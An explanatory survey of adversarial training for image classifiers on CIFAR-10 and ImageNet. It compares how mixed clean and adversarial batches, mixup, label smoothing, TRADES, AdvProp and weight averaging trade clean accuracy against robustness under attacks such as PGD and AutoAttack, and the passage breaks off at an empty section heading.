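# Mixup, soft labels and mixed batches in adversarial training

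## Adversarial training, its cost in clean accuracy, and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training makes an image classifier harder to fool. The trainer alters each training photograph to raise the network's error, then trains the network to label the altered version correctly. The resulting network withstands small malicious changes to its input far better than an ordinary one, but it gets more unaltered photographs wrong. Several methods are meant to recover some of the lost accuracy by changing the training examples or their labels. They put clean and altered images in the same batch, blend images with one another, or replace the label "cat" with a softer one such as "90% cat".

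Adversarial training methods are scored on clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack. Most published figures come from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

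Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found the change by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. Images altered this way are called adversarial examples.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of networks. For example, a linear unit multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds up the results. If every input shifts by a small amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the output rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. A CIFAR-10 image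 has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so shifting each by 8/255 in this way raises the output by about 96m.

The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. It is usually applied to the L-infinity distance, which measures only the largest change to any colour value, so the attacker may change every value by up to ε. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets a value of 100 become anything from 92 to 108. Researchers choose budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same. Even a classifier that resists all changes within the budget could still fail on a rotated or recoloured image.

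### The min-max objective and one step of PGD

The standard form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote it as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, θ the network's weights, δ the perturbation and L the loss, normally cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class). The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

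Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

where η is the step size and Π moves any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge. Suppose that a colour value of 100 stands at 107 after a random start, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. The attacker runs the altered image through the network, computes the loss, and works backwards to find how the loss responds to each colour value. Only the sign of that response matters. If it is positive for this value, the attacker adds 2 and gets 109, which lies outside the range from 92 to 108, and the projection brings it back to 108. A further clip keeps every value between 0 and 255. The other 3,071 values move at the same time, and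 the next step begins from the new image with a fresh gradient.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2, enough to move a pixel value almost all the way across its allowed range. They then treated the altered image as an ordinary training example and updated the weights by gradient descent. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the inner maximization is solved exactly. Neither condition holds for a real network, but the adversarial training loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

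Mądry and colleagues tested how good the approximation is by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The experiment could not rule out rare, isolated perturbations that do far more damage.

### What the robustness costs

Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, measured the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, a common image classifier with extra-wide layers. Ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 95.57%, and adversarial training with seven-step PGD and a budget of 8/255 reduced it to 87.68%. The error rate on clean test images nearly tripled, from 4.43% to 12.32%, while robust accuracy under PGD-20 (the same attack with twenty steps) rose from zero to 45.13%. Their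 adversarially trained baseline averages the loss on clean images with the loss on adversarial ones, so including clean images in training did not prevent the drop in clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues, with a somewhat different wide network, reported 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under PGD-20.

Researchers disagree about why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues point to the capacity of the network. Keeping a whole box around each image on the correct side of the boundary takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images alone, and a network too small to represent it loses clean accuracy in exchange for limited robustness. Some of their small networks ended up predicting the same class for every image. Others blame a shortage of data. Lamb and colleagues cite work by Raghunathan and others suggesting that adversarial training needs more examples to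 reach a given clean accuracy. Tsipras and others construct artificial data on which no robust classifier can be as accurate as a non-robust one, though it is unclear how closely photographs resemble such data. Lamb and colleagues also suggest that adversarial training leaves the network with less compressed internal features. They froze the features and trained a small network on top to memorise random labels for 10,000 examples. It reached 92.08% accuracy on the features of an ordinary network and 97.00% on those of an adversarially trained one, so the latter had kept more incidental detail. This evidence is indirect, since it shows that less compressed features accompany lower clean accuracy without showing that one causes the other. Blended images and softer labels might make up for scarce data or poorly compressed features, but they could not remove a conflict between accuracy and robustness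 that is built into the data.

### Mixup, label smoothing and weight averaging

Mixup trains a network on weighted averages of pairs of images, with the labels averaged by the same weights:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

The trainer draws the mixing weight λ at random, usually from a Beta distribution, which yields numbers between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.7, a colour value of 200 in a picture of a cat and 100 in a picture of a dog combine to give 170, and the label becomes 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. The cat picture's value has moved by 30 steps, almost four times the usual attack budget, in a direction that doesn't depend on the network's gradients. Mixup's training points are therefore quite different from those PGD produces.

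A label that spreads probability over several classes, as mixup's does, is a soft label. Label smoothing produces one without touching the image. With K classes, the true class receives probability s and the others share the rest equally:

$$q_k=\begin{cases}s & \text{if } k=y\\[2pt] \dfrac{1-s}{K-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For s = 0.9 and ten classes, each wrong class receives 0.1/9, or about 0.011. A network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct logit and the others grows, however large the gap already is. With the smoothed label, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the target. This happens when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.9/(0.1/9)) = ln 81, or about 4.4, and a larger gap raises the loss.

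Weight averaging leaves images and labels alone. Alongside the weights θ that training updates at each step t, the trainer keeps a running average:

$$\bar{\theta}_t=\tau\,\bar{\theta}_{t-1}+(1-\tau)\,\theta_t$$

Evaluation uses the averaged weights, while training continues from the ordinary ones. If τ = 0.9, a weight's current average is 1.0, and the latest step sets the weight itself to 2.0, the new average is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 1.1. In practice τ is much closer to 1, so the average smooths over hundreds or thousands of steps.

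### The attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes the least computation of the attacks in common use. It computes the gradient once and changes every colour value by the maximum allowed amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss: x + ε sgn(∇ₓL). For a linear two-class model, this is the most damaging perturbation possible. The loss of a deep network is not linear within the allowed range, so taking several small steps and recomputing the gradient at each one, as in PGD, works better. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty.

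PGD normally climbs the cross-entropy loss. An alternative goes back to Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, who found that the choice of objective can greatly change how well an attack works. Their original attacks search for small perturbations that push an image into a chosen class. In evaluations of adversarial training, "CW" usually means something simpler, PGD run on the margin between logits:

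$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y)=\max_{i\ne y} z_i - z_y$$

where z_i is the logit of class i. If the correct class has logit 5 and the runner-up 3, the margin is −2, and the attack has succeeded once it turns positive. Cross-entropy has no such direct link to the decision, and its gradient can vanish when a network is very confident. On the Mądry network the two objectives came out close, with 46.8% accuracy left after thirty steps on the CW loss.

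AutoAttack, the usual standard for measuring robustness on CIFAR-10, combines four attacks with fixed settings. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it to avoid having to tune an attack to each new defence, a step that many earlier evaluations had got wrong.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and carries over part of each previous move. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, and then resumes from the best point so far. The first version climbs cross-entropy for 100 iterations. The second uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), whose basic form is

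$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

where the denominator is the gap between the largest and the third-largest logit. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the correct class on top, the value is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiply all the logits by ten and the CW margin goes from −2 to −20, but the DLR stays at −0.5, so a defence cannot disturb this attack merely by rescaling its outputs. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant, which aims at nine wrong classes in turn. On CIFAR-10 that is all of them.

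The third component is the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision. Croce and Hein (2019) introduced it in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. At each step, FAB approximates the curved boundary between two classes with a flat surface. It finds the points on that surface nearest to the current image and to the original image, then moves to a weighted average of the two points. Once the image crosses into a wrong class, FAB moves it a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there, so the perturbation tends to shrink. An image counts as broken if the final perturbation fits within the budget. AutoAttack again runs the targeted version, with nine target classes.

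The fourth attack, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), uses no gradients, so it is a useful check for gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead attacks and make the model look more robust than it is. It starts from random vertical stripes that move each colour value up or down by the full budget. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position and sets each of the square's colour channels to the upper or lower limit at random. It keeps the change if the correct class's lead over the runner-up shrinks and discards it otherwise. The squares get smaller as the search goes on, and AutoAttack allows 5,000 queries to the network.

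An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. In practice the evaluator runs them in sequence, each on the images still correctly classified after the earlier attacks. On the Mądry network, cross-entropy Auto-PGD left 44.75% of test images correctly classified, targeted DLR 44.28%, FAB 44.75% and Square Attack 53.10%. Together they left 44.04%, against the 47.04% previously reported. The gradient attacks gave similar results on this network and Square Attack added little, but on a defence by Xiao and others, Square Attack cut accuracy to 20.44%, while FAB found no adversarial examples and left it at 79.28%.

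### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

True robust accuracy would be the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust models, note that computing it is intractable in general. An attack can only settle the matter in one direction. If it finds a perturbation that works, the image is not robust; if it finds none, a better attack might still find one. Every robust accuracy obtained from attacks therefore sits at or above the true figure:

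true robust accuracy ≤ AutoAttack accuracy ≤ accuracy under any one of its four parts.

Methods that prove robustness give a lower bound on it, but the bound is often far too low to be informative for networks that were not trained with the proof in mind.

Measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the soft labels produced by a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5% of images, but Carlini and Wagner designed attacks that succeeded on every image. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases and by more than thirty in eight.

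AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and because its settings are public and fixed, a defence can happen to resist attacks with those settings in particular. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs for the defence under test. It excludes some kinds of model, such as those with random components, because they tend to make standard attacks fail without being much more robust. A small gain under PGD-20 is weak evidence that one training method is better than another until AutoAttack or an adaptive attack confirms it.

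### Best and last checkpoints

Robust accuracy also depends on when training stops. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually holds steady or improves to the end. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images can fall while the network fits the adversarial training images better and better, an effect called robust overfitting. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Robust accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to an average of 48.6% over the last five epochs. Clean accuracy rose from 86.1% at the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to 86.6% at the end, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the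 problem.

Neither gentler learning-rate schedules nor wider networks removed the effect. At 8.2 percentage points, it is large enough to hide the difference between two training methods. Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% accuracy under PGD-20 with plain PGD training by keeping the best checkpoint. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean against robust error, had reported 56.6% with the same architecture and number of attack steps, and had looked like a clear advance over plain PGD training. A paper that compares its own method's best checkpoint with a baseline's last one can show a gain of several points that comes entirely from the choice of checkpoint.

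Picking the best checkpoint by its test-set score leaks information from the test set. Choosing it on held-out training images avoids this and gives nearly the same robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 images, chose the checkpoint by robust accuracy on those, and reached 53.1% on the test set with a smaller network, a pre-activation ResNet-18. Choosing with the test set would have given 53.3%. They also tried mixup during adversarial training on the same network. Robust accuracy was 53.7% at the best checkpoint but only 50.9% at the end of training, which is lower than plain adversarial training achieves with early stopping.

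### Where a method can intervene

In each round of adversarial training, the trainer picks a batch, attacks it, computes a loss against the labels and updates the weights. The trainer can change the composition of the batch by adding a loss on clean images to the loss on adversarial ones, and can choose how much each loss counts. The trainer can also change the input by blending images before the attack, after it, or along the perturbation found by the attack. Labels can be softened by a fixed amount, as in label smoothing, or by an amount that depends on how the image was blended or how far the attack moved it. Weight averaging keeps the loss the same and changes the weights used for evaluation. Many methods combine several of these changes. Interpolated adversarial training, for instance, changes the batch, the input and the label together, so a better score does not show which change caused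 the improvement.

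## Training on clean and adversarial examples together

The most direct way to protect clean accuracy during adversarial training is to keep some clean images in the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues did this when they introduced FGSM. For each image they averaged two losses:

$$\tilde L(\theta,x,y)=w\,L(\theta,x,y)+(1-w)\,L(\theta,x_{\mathrm{adv}},y)$$

Here x_adv is the image after one FGSM step against the current network, and w is the weight on the clean loss. They set w to 0.5 and tried no other value. Setting w = 1 gives ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues train only on PGD examples, which corresponds to w = 0.

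On MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten-digit images, the mixed loss raised both clean accuracy and robustness. One network's clean accuracy rose from 99.06% to 99.16%. A larger network overfitted under ordinary training and reached only 98.86%, but averaged 99.22% over five runs with the mixed loss. Accuracy under FGSM was 82.1% with the mixed loss, compared with 10.6% for an ordinarily trained network of this kind.

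The gain in clean accuracy disappeared on a larger dataset. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Instead of using every image in both forms, they replaced k of the m images in each batch with adversarial versions and gave those a relative weight r:

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+rk}\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{clean}}L(x_i,y_i)+r\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{adv}}L(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}},y_i)\Big)$$

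They used m = 32, k = 16 and r = 0.3, so clean images carried 16/(16 + 0.3 × 16), or 77%, of the total weight. Clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%, while accuracy under a one-step attack with a budget of 8/255 rose from 27.2% to 74.5%. They attribute the small loss to adversarial examples acting as a regulariser, which helps a network that overfits a small dataset but hurts one that already struggles to fit its training images.

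They also varied k. With four adversarial images in a batch of 32, clean accuracy was 78.3% and one-step accuracy was 69.4%. With sixteen, the figures were 77.6% and 76.1%, and with all 32, they were 76.3% and 75.9%. Replacing the last sixteen clean images lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and did not improve robustness.

The robustness in this experiment did not extend to multi-step attacks. When Kurakin and colleagues used several small steps instead of one to attack a network trained this way, its accuracy at 8/255 was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) traces such failures to a degenerate solution that single-step training permits. The network's loss becomes so uneven around each image that a linear approximation no longer predicts it, and a one-step attack along the gradient misses the damaging perturbations nearby. The k experiment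 measures a tradeoff between clean accuracy and resistance to a very weak attack, so it provides little evidence about how many clean images to use with PGD.

### What the clean weight does to the gradient

Each training step moves the network's weights against the gradient of the mixed loss, which is a weighted sum of two gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta\tilde L=w\,g_{\mathrm{clean}}+(1-w)\,g_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

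If the clean and adversarial gradients point the same way, w has little effect. But suppose that for one network weight the clean gradient is −2 and the adversarial gradient is +1. With w = 0.5 the weighted sum is −0.5, so the step raises the weight, while with w = 0.2 the sum is +0.4, so the step lowers it. Training settles where the weighted gradients cancel, and a larger w moves that point towards weights that suit clean images.

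When the mixed loss is minimised exactly, raising w cannot raise the average clean training loss or lower the average adversarial training loss. Let C and A be these clean and adversarial losses at the minimum for some w, and let C′ and A′ be their values at the minimum for a larger w. Each set of model weights does at least as well as the other on its own mixed loss, and adding those two inequalities gives C′ − C ≤ A′ − A. If A′ were less than A, then C′ would also be less than C, and the first set of model weights could not have been a minimum. So A′ ≥ A, and by the same reasoning C′ ≤ C. Test accuracy can behave differently, as it did on MNIST.

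Even when the clean and adversarial losses are weighted equally (w = 0.5), they can contribute unequally to the gradient. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct logit is p − 1, where p is the probability given to the correct class. Before weighting, a clean image with p = 0.99 produces a gradient of magnitude 0.01 at that logit, while its adversarial version with p = 0.40 produces one of 0.60. As the network gets better at classifying clean images, adversarial images therefore come to dominate the update.

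### Varying the clean share under PGD

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) varied the share of clean images while using a much stronger attack. They trained a ResNet-152, a deep image classifier, on ImageNet with 30-step PGD and a budget of 16/255. Every batch kept all its adversarial images and included all, some or none of their clean counterparts. The attacks push each image towards one randomly chosen class out of 1,000. This is harder than causing any mistake, so the robust accuracies are not comparable with those on CIFAR-10.

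| Clean images per 100 adversarial | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-10 | Accuracy under PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| 80 | 77.4% | 56.8% | 20.3% |
| 60 | 75.5% | 54.6% | 15.3% |
| 40 | 73.9% | 54.1% | 29.1% |
| 20 | 68.0% | 54.6% | 32.1% |
| 0 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |

Ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 78.9%, so the equal mixture recovered nearly all the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. Under PGD-10, it also appeared more robust than the network trained only on adversarial examples. Under a 2,000-step attack, however, its accuracy was 18.3 points lower than that network's. Between 500 and 2,000 steps, the equal mixture lost another 5.7 points, while the adversarial-only network lost 0.4. A longer attack might well reduce the mixed network's accuracy further.

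Increasing the share of clean images from zero to just 20% raised clean accuracy by 5.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by 7.1 points. Robust accuracy under PGD-2000 does not fall smoothly as the share grows, but the dip at 60% may be noise because there is only one result for each setting.

Mixed training also depended heavily on the strength of the training attack. When Xie and Yuille trained with five PGD steps instead of thirty, the network trained on the equal mixture had 0.0% accuracy under PGD-2000, while the adversarial-only network still had 35.9%.

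### The batch-normalisation problem

Xie and Yuille attributed much of this damage to batch normalisation, a standard component of image classifiers. A batch-normalisation layer rescales each internal activation a using the other images in the batch:

$$\hat a=g\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}+b$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the batch, and g and b are learned. At test time the layer uses running averages of μ and σ from training.

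Batch normalisation assumes that the images in a batch are alike. Suppose that an activation has mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and mean 1 and variance 2 on adversarial ones. An equal mixture has mean 0.5 and variance 1.75. After normalisation with these values, clean activations centre on −0.38 and adversarial ones on +0.38, so neither group is properly normalised. In Xie and Yuille's network, adversarial images produced larger means and variances than clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues had recommended putting both kinds of image in every batch because their network used batch normalisation.

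Xie and Yuille tried two remedies. The first gives the network separate batch-normalisation layers for clean and adversarial batches and shares all other layers. The second is group normalisation, which computes the mean and variance within each image and so never mixes statistics from clean and adversarial images.

| Training images | Normalisation at test time | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-2000 |
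|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | One set of batch-norm layers | 62.3% | 39.2% |
| Equal mixture | One set of batch-norm layers | 78.0% | 20.9% |
| Equal mixture | Separate layers, clean set | 79.3% | not given |
| Equal mixture | Separate layers, adversarial set | 64.4% | 38.3% |
| Equal mixture | Group normalisation | 67.5% | 39.0% |

The 79.3% and the 38.3% should not be combined into one result, because nobody knows at test time whether an image has been attacked, so the evaluator must choose one set of layers for every image. With the adversarial set of layers, including clean images in training raised clean accuracy by 2.1 points over adversarial-only training and lowered robust accuracy by 0.9 points. Group normalisation looks better, with clean accuracy 5.2 points higher and robust accuracy 0.2 points lower. But Xie and Yuille give no result for group normalisation without clean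 images, so the gain could come from the normalisation itself.

Xie and Yuille also took the network trained only on adversarial examples and retrained just its batch-normalisation layers on clean images, which raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. When they retrained those layers of an ordinary network on adversarial images, accuracy under PGD-2000 stayed at 0%. The shared filters must learn from adversarial examples for the network to be robust, but much of the clean accuracy depends on the normalisation.

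Xie and Yuille report that the collapse under strong attacks did not occur with a shared set of layers on ImageNet at a budget of 8/255, and they cite earlier work that found the same for CIFAR-10. They suggest that clean and adversarial activations differ less when perturbations are smaller and datasets are simpler.

Their explanation, that clean and adversarial images are two domains with different statistics, is also disputed. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) compares adversarial perturbations with random noise of the same size and finds no significant difference in how far each shifts the statistics from those of clean images. It rejects the claim that separate statistics explain the benefit, and proposes that the network is learning two tasks rather than handling two domains. Each set of layers has its own learned g and b as well as its own means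 and variances. The dispute does not affect the accuracies in the table.

### AdvProp and MixProp

AdvProp, from *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019), also uses separate normalisation, but solely to improve clean accuracy. For each clean batch, the trainer creates an adversarial batch by attacking the network with its auxiliary normalisation layers switched on. The clean batch then goes through the main normalisation layers and the adversarial batch through the auxiliary ones, and the trainer updates the network on the equally weighted sum of the two losses. The perturbation budgets are small, between 1/255 and 4/255.

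The experiments used EfficientNet, a family of classifiers numbered by size, on ImageNet. Training the mid-sized B3 on adversarial images alone reduced clean accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%. Adding a final period of training on clean images brought it back to 81.5%. The same schedule gave the larger B7 an accuracy of 84.8%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary training, and AdvProp raised this to 85.2%. Its gain over ordinary training was at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than B4 and at least 0.6 for larger ones, which fits the view that adversarial examples help mainly by preventing overfitting.

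At test time AdvProp discards the auxiliary layers and uses the main ones. Xie and colleagues report better accuracy on blurred, noisy and stylised photographs, but these distortions are fixed, not designed by an attacker to fool the network. Xie and Yuille measured robustness to PGD with the adversarial layers in place, so their results do not carry over to AdvProp, which discards those layers. An AdvProp network is best regarded as a more accurate ordinary classifier, and its clean accuracy does not show that adversarial training can make a network robust without lowering its accuracy on clean images.

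AdvProp also takes a lot of computation, because it runs an attack on every batch. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) keeps the two sets of layers and reduces the computation needed for the adversarial examples. In *MixProp*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022) replaced the adversarial examples with mixup images, which they sent through the auxiliary layers. The loss adds the cross-entropy on the clean image to the usual mixup loss. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, an epoch of MixProp with ResNet-18 took 198 seconds, compared with 285 for AdvProp with a one-step attack and 163 for ordinary training.

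MixProp did better than AdvProp in three of the four comparisons. On CIFAR-100, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, a pre-activation ResNet-18 reached 75.68% with ordinary training, 75.06% with AdvProp, 77.54% with plain mixup and 78.05% with MixProp. Most of the gain came from mixup, and the separate layers added only half a point. On ImageNet-100 with ResNet-50, AdvProp reached 86.18% and MixProp 85.64%. The evaluation used clean and distorted images but no adversarial attacks, so these results are evidence about clean accuracy only.

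### TRADES

The mixed loss asks for the correct label on both versions of an image. TRADES asks for the correct label on the clean version and for agreement between the two. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived it by splitting robust error into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. With several classes, the usual form of the loss is

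$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

where p_θ(x) is the network's predicted distribution over the classes. The KL divergence is zero when the two predictions match and grows as they separate. The attacker looks for the perturbation that changes the prediction most, and β sets the price of that change.

The two losses differ most on images that the network already gets wrong. If the network assigns a clean picture of a cat probabilities of 0.4 for cat and 0.6 for dog, and no perturbation changes them, the adversarial term of the mixed loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92, while the TRADES penalty is zero. The two terms are much closer if the network assigns the clean picture a probability of 0.99 for cat and the attack reduces this to 0.60. The adversarial cross-entropy is then 0.51 and the KL penalty is 0.46.

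A large β can make predictions on clean and adversarial inputs agree more but reduce accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues illustrate this with inputs on a line from 0 to 1, cut into strips of width ε with alternating labels. The classifier that follows the strips makes no clean errors, but an attacker can move every input into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. TRADES tends towards the first classifier as β approaches zero and towards the second as β grows. In this example, the perturbation moves an input into a region where the true label differs. It is unclear how closely photographs resemble this example, as with the artificial data of Tsipras and others.

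### Generalist++ and a comparison on CIFAR-10

All these losses combine the two goals within a single update. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, trained for them separately and combined the resulting weights. Their method extends a 2023 conference paper and works with two learners of the same architecture. One trains on PGD examples with weights θ₁, the other on clean images with weights θ₂, and each can have its own learning rate and optimiser. After every step a third, global network takes in a mixture of the two:

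$$\theta_g\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g+0.001\,\big(\gamma\theta_1+(1-\gamma)\theta_2\big)$$

From epoch 75 of 120, the trainer periodically copies the global weights back into both learners, which then continue training separately. This keeps the learners' weights close to each other. Averaging the weights of two networks that have drifted far apart can produce a poor network. Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on how sensitive the global network is to single training examples, and this bound grows with the squared distance between the learners and the previous global weights. Only the global network is kept at the end, so the final model is no larger than usual.

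They compared it with the main alternatives on CIFAR-10, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their adversarial learner used ten-step PGD, and they tested with AutoAttack. WRN-32-10 is a wide residual network.

| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-32-10, clean | WRN-32-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, adversarial only | 84.32% | 44.37% | 87.32% | 46.11% |
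| Equal clean and adversarial loss | 87.34% | 40.06% | 89.27% | 44.81% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 87.88% | 40.32% | 87.20% | 49.81% |
| Generalist++, clean and L-infinity learners | 89.09% | 46.07% | 91.03% | 52.91% |

Compared with adversarial-only training, the mixed loss raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness on both networks. On ResNet-18 it gained 3.0 points of clean accuracy and lost 4.3 under AutoAttack, and on the wide network it gained 2.0 and lost 1.3. TRADES performed almost the same as the mixed loss on ResNet-18. On the wide network, TRADES matched the clean accuracy of adversarial-only training and was 3.7 points more robust. The table includes only β = 1, so the results don't show which loss offers the better range of trade-offs between accuracy and robustness.

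Generalist++ scores highest in every column of the table and is the only method to beat adversarial-only training on both measures for both networks. The margin was smaller on ImageNet, where clean accuracy rose from 64.02% to 65.48% and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 34.96% to 35.88%, using ResNet-50, a budget of 4/255 and 5,000 test images.

Separating the two goals may not fully explain these gains. The global network is a running average of weights, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that weight averaging improves both clean and robust accuracy. The schedule that worked best kept γ at 1 for most of training and lowered it late, so until then the global network averaged only the adversarial learner's weights. Their comparison does not include plain PGD training with the same averaging, and they do not say whether the baselines come from the best or the last checkpoint. An averaged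 PGD baseline, scored at a stated checkpoint, would show how much the clean learner adds.

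## What mixup does to robustness without adversarial training

Unlike adversarial training, mixup needs no attack during training, so it takes little more compute than ordinary training, and it usually raises clean accuracy. Early tests suggested that it also made networks more robust, but mainly to single-step attacks. In *mixup*, the paper that introduced the method, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) attacked ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. Under FGSM, which takes one step, the mixup network kept 24.8% accuracy and an ordinary one 9.3%. Under an attack that took ten smaller steps, they kept 0.4% and 0.1%.

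A transfer attack creates adversarial examples on one network and tries them on others. In the ten-step version, with examples created on an ordinary network, the mixup network kept 59.1% accuracy and a second ordinary network kept 42.7%. Part of that gap may arise because the second ordinary network is more similar to the source network than the mixup network is.

### One-step and multi-step attacks on CIFAR-10

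Lamb and colleagues ran a fuller comparison with a budget of 8/255. They included manifold mixup, which blends the two images' activations at a layer chosen at random on each update. The adversarially trained networks in the table were also trained on clean images.

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | Ordinary | 95.57% | 43.08% | 0.17% | 0.00% |
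| Wide residual network | Mixup | 96.75% | 67.37% | 7.25% | 0.73% |
| Wide residual network | Manifold mixup | 96.85% | 61.59% | 10.23% | 1.66% |
| Wide residual network | Adversarial | 87.68% | 58.13% | 49.03% | 45.13% |
| Pre-activation ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.12% | 21.89% | 0.15% | 0.00% |
| Pre-activation ResNet-18 | Mixup | 95.58% | 61.68% | 2.52% | 0.12% |
| Pre-activation ResNet-18 | Manifold mixup | 95.90% | 62.43% | 11.50% | 2.20% |
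| Pre-activation ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 85.88% | 51.44% | 42.24% | 39.00% |

The wide network trained with mixup classifies fewer than 1% of images correctly under PGD-20. Testing with FGSM alone would make it look more robust than adversarial training, because its accuracy under that attack is 9.2 points higher.

On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, mixup raised the wide network's accuracy under FGSM from 60.64% to 73.07%, while its accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 1.41% to 1.22%. Manifold mixup did slightly better under PGD-20, but its accuracy did not exceed 6.0% in any of the four combinations of network and dataset. *Manifold Mixup* (2018), which introduced that variant, reports 77.5% under FGSM on CIFAR-10 and no significant improvement under multi-step attacks.

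*Puzzle Mix* (2020), a later variant, reports better resistance to PGD at 4/255 on CIFAR-100 than other mixup methods. The network in that test was also trained with adversarial perturbations, applied with probability 0.1, so the result doesn't show the effect of mixing alone.

### The gradient penalty in the mixup loss

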